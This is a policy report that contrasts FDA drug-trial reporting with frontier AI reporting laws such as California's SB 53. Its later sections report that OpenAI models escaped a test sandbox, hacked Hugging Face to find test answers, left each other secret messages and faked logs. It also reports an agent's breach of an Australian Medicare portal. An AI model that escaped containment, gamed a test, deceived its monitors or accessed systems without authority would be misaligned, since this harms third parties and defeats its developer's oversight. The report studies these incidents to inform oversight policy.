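*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared what the FDA knew about 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read. Turner had worked as a medical reviewer at the agency. The team collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials involving 12,564 patients, some from its website and the rest from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom of information requests. They then looked for a journal article on each trial, and wrote to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one.

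The FDA had judged each trial by the primary outcome in its protocol, the plan the company wrote before the trial. Turner and colleagues classed a trial as questionable if the FDA had found it neither positive nor clearly negative.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
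| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA had counted 38 positive trials out of 74, or 51%. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the planned primary outcome had not reached statistical significance. Nine of these articles omitted that outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result.

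Turner and colleagues also calculated each drug's effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average results divided by the spread (standard deviation) of patients' scores. The overall effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated the benefit by about a third. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average patient on one of these drugs did better than 66% of placebo patients according to the journals, but 62% according to the FDA's data.

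That gap can leave a later trial with too few patients. Researchers who relied on the effect size reported in journals would plan for about 94 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If the true effect size was 0.31, their chance would be only about 57%.

Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials. They couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Because they ignored articles that combined several trials, they probably counted as unpublished some trials that had appeared in those articles.

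### How the FDA could see the other half

Companies had to tell the FDA in advance about every trial they intended to use in an application, and the protocol had to specify how they would collect and analyse the data. They later had to report the results of that planned analysis and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians used to check the companies' work.

Most of the FDA's advantage probably came from having the list of trials and their protocols. To learn that the 22 unpublished trials had disappointing results, it needed to know the trials existed and be able to demand their results. To recognize that the 11 articles were misleading, it needed to know which outcome the company had originally chosen. Neither task strictly required individual patient records, but without them the FDA would have had to trust the company to carry out the planned analysis honestly, and companies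 would have known that nobody could check.

The FDA also had much more leverage over drug applications than it uses over the public registry, because a company that leaves out required data risks not getting its drug approved.

But having full trial data doesn't necessarily make the FDA strict. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that vilazodone, which the FDA approved in 2011, had positive results in two trials and negative results in five. The manufacturer published only the two positive trials. One review article called the others "astonishingly unfavorable". The FDA generally looks for two convincing trials, and negative results in other trials don't automatically prevent approval.

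The unpublished trials still weaken the evidence. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour in any one trial. The chance of two such results from two trials is about 1 in 1,600, but the chance of at least two from seven is about 1 in 83. The FDA could make the second calculation, while a doctor who knew only the published articles would have made the first. Some of the failed trials tested doses that the FDA did not go on to approve, so the evidence was probably a little stronger than two successes in seven trials suggests.

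The 2022 study compared trials of the older antidepressants with 30 trials of vilazodone and three other antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged half of the newer drugs' trials positive. Journal articles accurately reported seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). In the original paper, the figure was three of 36, or four of 37 by the later study's count. Six of the newer drugs' other eight negative trials remained unpublished. The manufacturer of desvenlafaxine combined the last two in a single article, used a different method to handle patients who dropped out, and presented the pooled result as positive.

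Journals overstated the newer drugs' effect size by 0.05, half as much as before. The overstatement almost disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved. Turner and colleagues think registration and reporting laws played a major part in the improvement, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced it anyway. The sample is also small, and five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone.

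### What the refusal letters show

These comparisons include only approved drugs, so they can't show how often full trial data led the FDA to reject a drug. When the FDA rejects an application, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why it can't approve the application in its present form. For most of the FDA's history, outsiders usually saw such a letter only if the drug later won approval, and otherwise had to rely on the company's own announcement.

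In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these refusal letters, sent between 2008 and 2013, with the companies' press releases. They found that 87% of the letters raised a safety or effectiveness problem. These refusals are the best evidence that confidential trial data change what the regulator does, because the FDA gave written reasons for each decision.

The companies' press releases covered only 93 of the 687 points in the FDA's letters, or 14%. Companies issued no release for 11 of the letters, and for 13 others the release didn't mention any of the FDA's points. The 14% figure makes the companies look worse than they were, because a letter can include many minor points that investors don't need to know about. Other omissions are much harder to excuse. In 32 letters the FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and companies left this out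 in 13 cases. In seven letters it noted a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned it.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters about applications submitted between 2020 and 2024. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that all of them concerned products the FDA later approved, and that most were already public, though harder to find. The September batch was more useful because it contained 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications, and the FDA promised to release future letters soon after sending them.

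Prompt release of the FDA's complete response letters lets investors and journalists check a company's announcement within days, though it tells the FDA nothing new, since the agency wrote the letters. *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, warns drug companies that shareholders and enforcement agencies may use any discrepancy against them. A company that would once have left out the need for another trial now has a good reason to mention it.

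The FDA can easily stop publishing the letters, though. It paused publication in April 2026 after a drug company, which Fierce Biotech could not name, filed a petition against the policy. The pause became widely known on July 8, and two days later the agency posted a new batch. Fierce Biotech and BioSpace counted 14 letters in it, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) gives 16. Nobody appears to have repeated Lurie's comparison using the newer letters, so it isn't clear whether companies have become more candid.

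### Seventy urgent reports a day

The FDA has had much less success with the urgent safety reports that companies file during trials. From 2006 to 2014, its cancer and blood disease office alone received an average of 17,686 a year, or about 70 every working day. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016) checked a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and found that only 22 (14%) were informative.

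A company should send an urgent report only if the event is serious, unexpected and plausibly caused by the drug. According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), 54% of the 160 sampled reports described reactions that the drug's documents already listed, and only 38 reports met all three conditions. Of those 38, 16 described "anticipated" events, which are common in the patients being studied whether or not they take the drug, leaving 22 reports.

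With a sample of this size, the true share of informative reports could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 20%. Even at 20%, four in five reports would have been of little use.

Safety reporting can be useful even when only a small share of reports are informative. If 14% was typical, the office was still receiving about 2,400 informative reports a year, and one early warning of a lethal reaction could justify reading many useless ones. But reviewers must be able to find the important reports among the other 15,000, and the FDA officials who did the audit thought the volume could make real dangers harder to detect. NHTSA had a much smaller version of this problem when duplicate crash reports confused its staff.

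Companies must also send these reports to the doctors running the trial, who have even less time for them. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), which promotes better ways of running trials, surveyed doctors and companies and held a meeting about the problem. Doctors' representatives and patient advocates at the meeting said the volume of reports made it hard to pick out information relevant to the patients in a trial (CTTI, 2015).

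### Why companies report too much

Drug companies have an incentive to report too much, the opposite of the incentive that distorted California's disengagement reports. Their urgent safety reports are confidential and nobody ranks companies by them, so a company that files an unnecessary one loses little more than the time spent preparing it. But a company that leaves out a report that later turns out to matter could face trouble at an FDA inspection or a lawsuit from an injured patient's family.

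Companies also gave CTTI less defensive reasons. They found it hard to tell how much evidence of causation was enough, and rules in other countries differed from the FDA's. Many were reluctant to overrule a doctor at the trial site who thought the drug was responsible, even though the rules give the company the final judgment. The FDA and the doctors both wanted companies to make that judgment, because a company can see every case while a doctor sees only a few.

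Most of these companies were probably being cautious rather than trying to hide bad news, but the result resembles gaming and has much the same effect on the FDA's reviewers.

### Asking companies to use judgment

The FDA recognised the problem long before the audit. In *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), the agency wrote that over-reporting might be complicating or delaying its detection of dangers, and called uninterpretable reports "noise". Under the new rule, in force from March 2011, companies were to send an urgent report only if they had some evidence that the drug had caused the event. Except in unusual cases, they were also not to report events that the trial was designed to count, such as deaths in a trial of survival.

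The rule also added a requirement that companies send urgent reports if a pooled analysis of several studies suggested a significant risk, or if a known serious reaction was occurring more often than they had predicted.

Regulators can learn more from pooled cases than from separate reports, because a single case is often impossible to interpret. Suppose a cancer trial has 1,000 patients on a new drug and 1,000 on the standard treatment, and 42 of them have heart attacks. A reviewer who reads the 42 reports one at a time can't tell whether the drug caused any of the heart attacks, because older people with cancer sometimes have them anyway. But if the pooled data show that 30 of the 42 patients were on the new drug and 12 were on the standard treatment, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

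According to CTTI, the FDA expected the rule to cut the number of reports by about 90%. Instead, the average number per drug application rose slightly in the FDA's cancer office. Many respondents to a survey of 20 sponsors believed they had cut individual reports by 40% to 75%, but FDA audits found that up to 80% of reports still didn't comply. These companies may have been unusually diligent, or they may have overestimated their progress. The FDA's figures are more reliable because they come from the reports it received.

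A few companies showed that large reductions in reports were possible. Merck cut its reports by 90% after it critically reviewed old ones, trained its staff on what counts as evidence of causation and recruited doctors who supported the change. Eli Lilly cut its reports by 50% to 80%, partly by having a team outside the trial compare events in the treatment groups. Companies that had received the FDA's comments on their plans found it easier to change. These examples suggest that fear and uncertainty were bigger obstacles than the work itself, though companies with poor results were less likely to present them at a meeting.

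Pooled analysis also carries a risk, because somebody has to know which patients received the drug to compare the groups. Trials usually conceal this information so that it can't influence doctors or patients. A company that checks it too often, or lets the wrong people see it, could damage the trial.

The FDA finalized its guidance on safety reporting in December 2025, 15 years after the rule it explains. The agency had issued guidance in 2012, a draft on pooled analysis in 2015 and another draft in 2021. The final version, which isn't binding, revised the recommended methods so that companies would have less need to reveal which treatment each participant was taking (FDA, 2025). It also gave companies more freedom to choose who reviews the pooled data (Eglovitch, 2025).

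Since April 1, 2026, the FDA has also required commercial sponsors to file individual cases as structured electronic data. Companies previously sent these reports as PDF files, which the agency called "inefficient and labor intensive" to review and track, according to Eglovitch (2024), in *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*. Dr Chuk, one of the FDA officials behind the audit, told Oncology Practice Management that an electronic format would help to detect real dangers and identify uninformative reports. That seems likely, since a computer can sort and count structured records. But a new format can't supply evidence of causation that the company never collected, and the experts at the 2015 meeting thought improving the reports was more important than improving the software.

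### Rosiglitazone

Even a good pooled analysis may not lead to a quick warning. GlaxoSmithKline began selling the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) in 1999. In 2004 the company settled a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused it of concealing trial results for the antidepressant paroxetine. As part of the settlement, it agreed to publish summaries of its trials, including those of rosiglitazone, in an online register.

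Two researchers outside the company, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, used the register to find trials that had never appeared in a journal. Their pooled analysis of 42 trials appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2007. Patients on rosiglitazone had 43% higher odds of a heart attack, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. The FDA issued a public safety alert the same day, and in November it added a prominent warning about heart risks to the drug's label.

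The FDA had known about the possible danger for months. In August 2006 GlaxoSmithKline had given it a similar pooled analysis, also of 42 trials, which put the increase in heart problems caused by poor blood supply at about 31%. The agency was still working on its own analysis when the outside researchers published theirs. The FDA had the expertise to assess the company's finding, but most patients and doctors learned of it only when outsiders could do the same calculation.

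The FDA had good reasons to hesitate. Both estimates were imprecise, most of the trials were short and had not been designed to measure heart attacks, and other studies had conflicting results. The agency severely restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after experts re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks. The case is therefore weak evidence that the FDA missed a dangerous drug, but much stronger evidence that publication affects when a regulator warns the public. The FDA issued its warning on the day the article appeared, after nine months without one.

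Under the 2010 rule, a company that found such a pattern during a drug trial would have to send the FDA an urgent report. The rule sets no deadline for the FDA to act on the report.

### Tracing decisions back to their source

To find out what urgent reports contribute, the FDA could review each trial that it stopped or changed for safety reasons over several years and record whether the first sign of trouble came from a single urgent report, a pooled analysis, a yearly update or a phone call from the company. If single reports were often first, the FDA would have a good case for continuing to accept many uninformative ones. If they almost never were, it could safely require far fewer of them.

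It could also repeat the 2015 audit, now that companies file structured data and have final guidance. A random sample of 1,000 reports would estimate the share of informative reports to within about two or three percentage points. The sample should also include companies' decisions not to report, because a company could reach a high share by sending fewer reports of every kind, including important ones.

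It is unclear how much the raw patient records add to a trial's protocol and planned analysis. To find out, the FDA could ask one group of reviewers to judge a set of past trials from the company's analysis alone, and another to judge the same trials with the patient records. If the two groups nearly always agreed, a regulator with fewer statisticians could get most of the benefit of full trial data by requiring a complete list of trials and a plan for each. If they often disagreed, someone other than the company would also need to analyse the results, even when the company had followed its plan.

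## What frontier AI reporting laws have shown regulators so far

Laws that require reports from frontier AI developers are much newer than those for drugs, where regulators have had decades to learn which reports they can use. The main American AI reporting law, California's SB 53, took effect in January 2026. State officials may have learned something from its confidential filings, but no publicly known decision is based on them. The best-known AI incident of 2026 became known because the two companies involved announced it, and a state official said that SB 53 had not required a report.

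### The short-lived federal demand

The federal government required reports first, through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their test results and how they protected their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). California later chose the same threshold.

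The department ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The department does not appear to have published anything about what the companies sent, and no decision about a particular model is known to have resulted from that information. The reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months, so this is weak evidence of what a longer-lasting federal system could have achieved.

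### What California requires

SB 53 applies to developers of models above the same computing threshold and places extra duties on large developers, those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Its model reports must summarise its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

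Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The developer decides much of what these documents contain. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

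The internal-use summary is the only regular filing that can cover a model the company never releases. But a company has to summarise only the assessments it carries out, and the law doesn't say how thorough they must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a duty gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. A large developer would find it hard to skip them altogether, because it must describe how it assesses internal use in its framework and then follow that framework.

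### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so a shorter deadline does not make any more incidents reportable.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its requirements for these models took effect in August 2025. Developers that signed a voluntary code of practice agreed to send the EU's AI Office a confidential report on each model, generally by the time they release it. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand documents and evaluate models itself, and the European Commission can fine a developer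 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Main filings | Who can read them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Training plans, security, test results | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frameworks and model reports | Public, with redactions | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | State officials | In force since January 2026 |
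| New York RAISE Act | Frameworks and incident reports | Public for frameworks, state for incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frameworks and incident reports | Public for frameworks, state for incidents | Enacted |
| EU AI Act and code | Model reports and incident reports | AI Office | In force, with full powers since August 2026 |

The EU's code also treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt, which the American state laws generally do not. The AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it, so some of what the AI Office learns could reach American officials. Arnold and Llerena recommend such agreements because the European filings may contain information that American agencies have no power to demand.

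*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an AEI report on the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. AEI is a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation. Outsiders have so far had little chance to check whether the reports these laws require are helping officials write better rules.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can read a developer's framework and model reports, but the developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

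SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs companies and members of the public to a confidential portal. The legislature's reason for the exemption was that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is sensible for a weakness that a company has not yet fixed, but the exemption has no time limit, so it also covers reports about weaknesses fixed long ago.

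The first official information should come in an anonymised summary of the incidents that California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has reviewed. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, Cal OES's entry in the state's list of agency reports, gives the due date as January 1, 2027. The attorney general must start publishing a similar summary of whistleblower reports the same month.

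Readers are unlikely to learn much from either summary. Few companies are large enough to be covered, so almost any detail about an incident could identify the developer, and officials may leave most details out. A count of zero would be especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition excluded what did happen, or that companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

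The internal-use summaries may never become public in any form, because the law doesn't require a published digest of them. It limits access to officials with a specific need to know. It lets the office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but doesn't give the same permission for internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this kind of restriction confusing, because these summaries are perhaps the most likely to contain something important to national security, which the federal government would have to handle.

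### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a framework

The first public dispute over SB 53 began less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework called for extra safeguards at that level and that OpenAI had released the coding model without them. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

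In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

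This reply has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies. The Midas Project argued that the company could not rule out this ability, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Second, OpenAI published its reading of the framework in the same document as the model's test results, so outsiders can't tell whether it had read the framework that way before it ran the tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, wrote that the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

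The dispute shows that published plans can be useful. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because both the framework and the model report were public. Researchers catch outcome switching in the same way, by comparing a paper with its registry entry. But a vague framework lets a developer choose its meaning later, just as a vaguely registered outcome does for a trial sponsor. SB 53 requires developers to justify a change only if it is a "material modification", and the law doesn't specify when a clarification counts as one.

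OpenAI's claim of ambiguity might help it less in court than in public. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework required.

No court has had to do so yet. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no official finding has become public. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Officials should find it easier to verify that a document is missing than that a safeguard is missing, because they don't have to judge how autonomous a model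 is.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

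The models obtained a limited amount of private data. The main model was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so SB 53 did not require a public model report on it. Arnold and Llerena call the break-in the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet publicly available.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August, shows that there were warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. After an internal system failed, OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, made some fixes and resumed testing. The break-in followed within about a week. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

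The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the discovery differently. It says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks.

If the break-in had been reportable, these dates would have mattered because the 15 days run from discovery. The deadline would have been August 4 if counted from July 20. If counted from July 5, it would have been July 20, the day before OpenAI told the public. As with Ford's crash reports, a company that notices a problem later gets a later deadline.

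### Why the law did not require a report

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly committee that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and an event qualifies if it fits any one of them.

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Hugging Face break-in |
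|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if this "results in death or bodily injury" | Nobody was hurt |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The harm was far too small |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", under further conditions | Arguable |

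The second kind depends on how the law defines catastrophic risk. The definition requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The models did both, but the damage was far below the required scale.

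Only the fourth kind doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. It has three conditions, all of which must be met. Arnold and Llerena examine each one.

First, the model must use deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer. In July it was unclear whether the models had hidden anything or had only used every means available to solve the task. The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. It found that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Snow had given his view more than two weeks before the investigation was published.

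Second, the deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking skills within a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, a developer could lose control of a model during almost any test without having to report it under this clause.

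Third, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this was the hardest condition to meet, because an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the condition concerns risk, not harm already done, and the models had carried out a cyberattack lasting several days without human direction, which is one of the types of conduct that the law associates with catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. A reasonable official could have decided either way on whether the incident met this condition.

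Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible but not obviously right, especially after the August findings. A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That is true, but few such incidents involve a company's own models escaping and attacking someone else.

The definition also requires the developer to reach a difficult conclusion before it reports anything. Deciding whether a model was being deceptive, or what its behaviour indicates about future catastrophes, can take weeks of investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so the law should not require a company to have it before reporting. If the developer decides that the conditions are not met, it files nothing, and the state may never learn that it made that decision.

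Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in if the governor had not vetoed it.

### What a report would have added

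Even if the break-in had qualified, SB 53 would have required only four items in the incident report: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was connected with internal use of a model. The law does not require the date of discovery, so an official reading the report might be unable to tell whether the company had filed it on time.

Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know: how hard it was to escape from the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether there had been earlier warnings, and what OpenAI would change before it resumed testing. OpenAI voluntarily answered some of these questions, but not until late August.

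SB 53 also provides for little follow-up after an incident report. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, whereas NHTSA's crash order requires updates. The law does not expressly empower the Office of Emergency Services to demand logs or interview staff. The office can adopt regulations only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules, not to widen the definition of an incident.

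The outside investigation could not fill all of these gaps because OpenAI set its scope. METR and Redwood Research examined activity from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular behaviour in May. They agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings are good evidence of what the models did but do not address whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

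An employee could legally have told the state more than OpenAI was required to report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. Other employees who noticed something odd might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

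### Investigations that began without a mandatory report

On August 4, several state attorneys general responded to the break-in with a joint letter to OpenAI, criticising the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general opened a formal investigation the same month and announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

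California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

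The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint could still include a claim based on SB 53, because the unfair competition law also covers conduct that breaks other laws. But the state did not need a new AI law to sue, and it obtained information through a subpoena rather than routine filings.

Federal regulators also used older powers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety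 probe* (2026).

An agency can get far more detail from a subpoena than from an SB 53 incident report, but it has to know what to ask about. NHTSA starts some of its investigations from its crash reports. In the Hugging Face case, the first lead came from the victim's announcement and OpenAI's admission.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody announced the breach at the time, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

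SB 53 would have done little for Australia. Without deaths, injuries or enormous damage, the breach could have been reportable only as deception of the developer. Even then, the report would have gone confidentially to California, which has no duty to pass it to the victim. Data breach laws generally require the hacked organisation to notify people, but it can do so only once it knows about the breach. In a case like this, the developer's logs may contain the best evidence of what happened, so requiring the developer to tell the victim would be at least as useful as requiring it to tell the state.

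Voluntary disclosure can also create legal trouble for companies. After OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, it faced letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. But Arnold and Llerena warn that, under a voluntary system, candid companies attract more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from test environments, KQED pointed out that other developers' models might have escaped too.

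### Proposals for wider reporting

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21 OpenAI, which supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it, asked California to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

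This wording would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in, without requiring proof of deception or an injury. A duty to monitor would also make it harder for a company to avoid reporting by not looking. But the proposal focuses on harm to third parties, so it might not cover the signs OpenAI saw in May, when models were reaching the internet but had not yet broken into another company. A report at that point would have been most useful to a regulator.

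*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argues that the cost of monitoring could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepts that the safeguards may be necessary. California could reduce this problem by applying the monitoring duty only to large developers, as it already does with safety frameworks, while requiring every frontier developer to report the incidents it finds.

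OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the governor took up the issue himself. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes a September order that required state agencies to develop new rules and revived parts of SB 1047, including a way to shut down dangerous models. The recommendations followed on November 18.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that go well beyond reporting. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. The recommendations also call for wider incident reporting and for verified plans to contain and shut down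 models.

The announcement doesn't specify which incidents companies would have to report. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they treat sorting that information as an important design choice. As a more specific starting point, Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. The state could accept a brief notice at first and ask for details once the company had the incident under control. An agency with the power to revise the categories could drop events it no longer learned from.

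That power is important because SB 53's yearly update process doesn't require a review of the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. A spokesperson for the governor told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the Department of Technology only has to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must do so every year, starting in January 2027.

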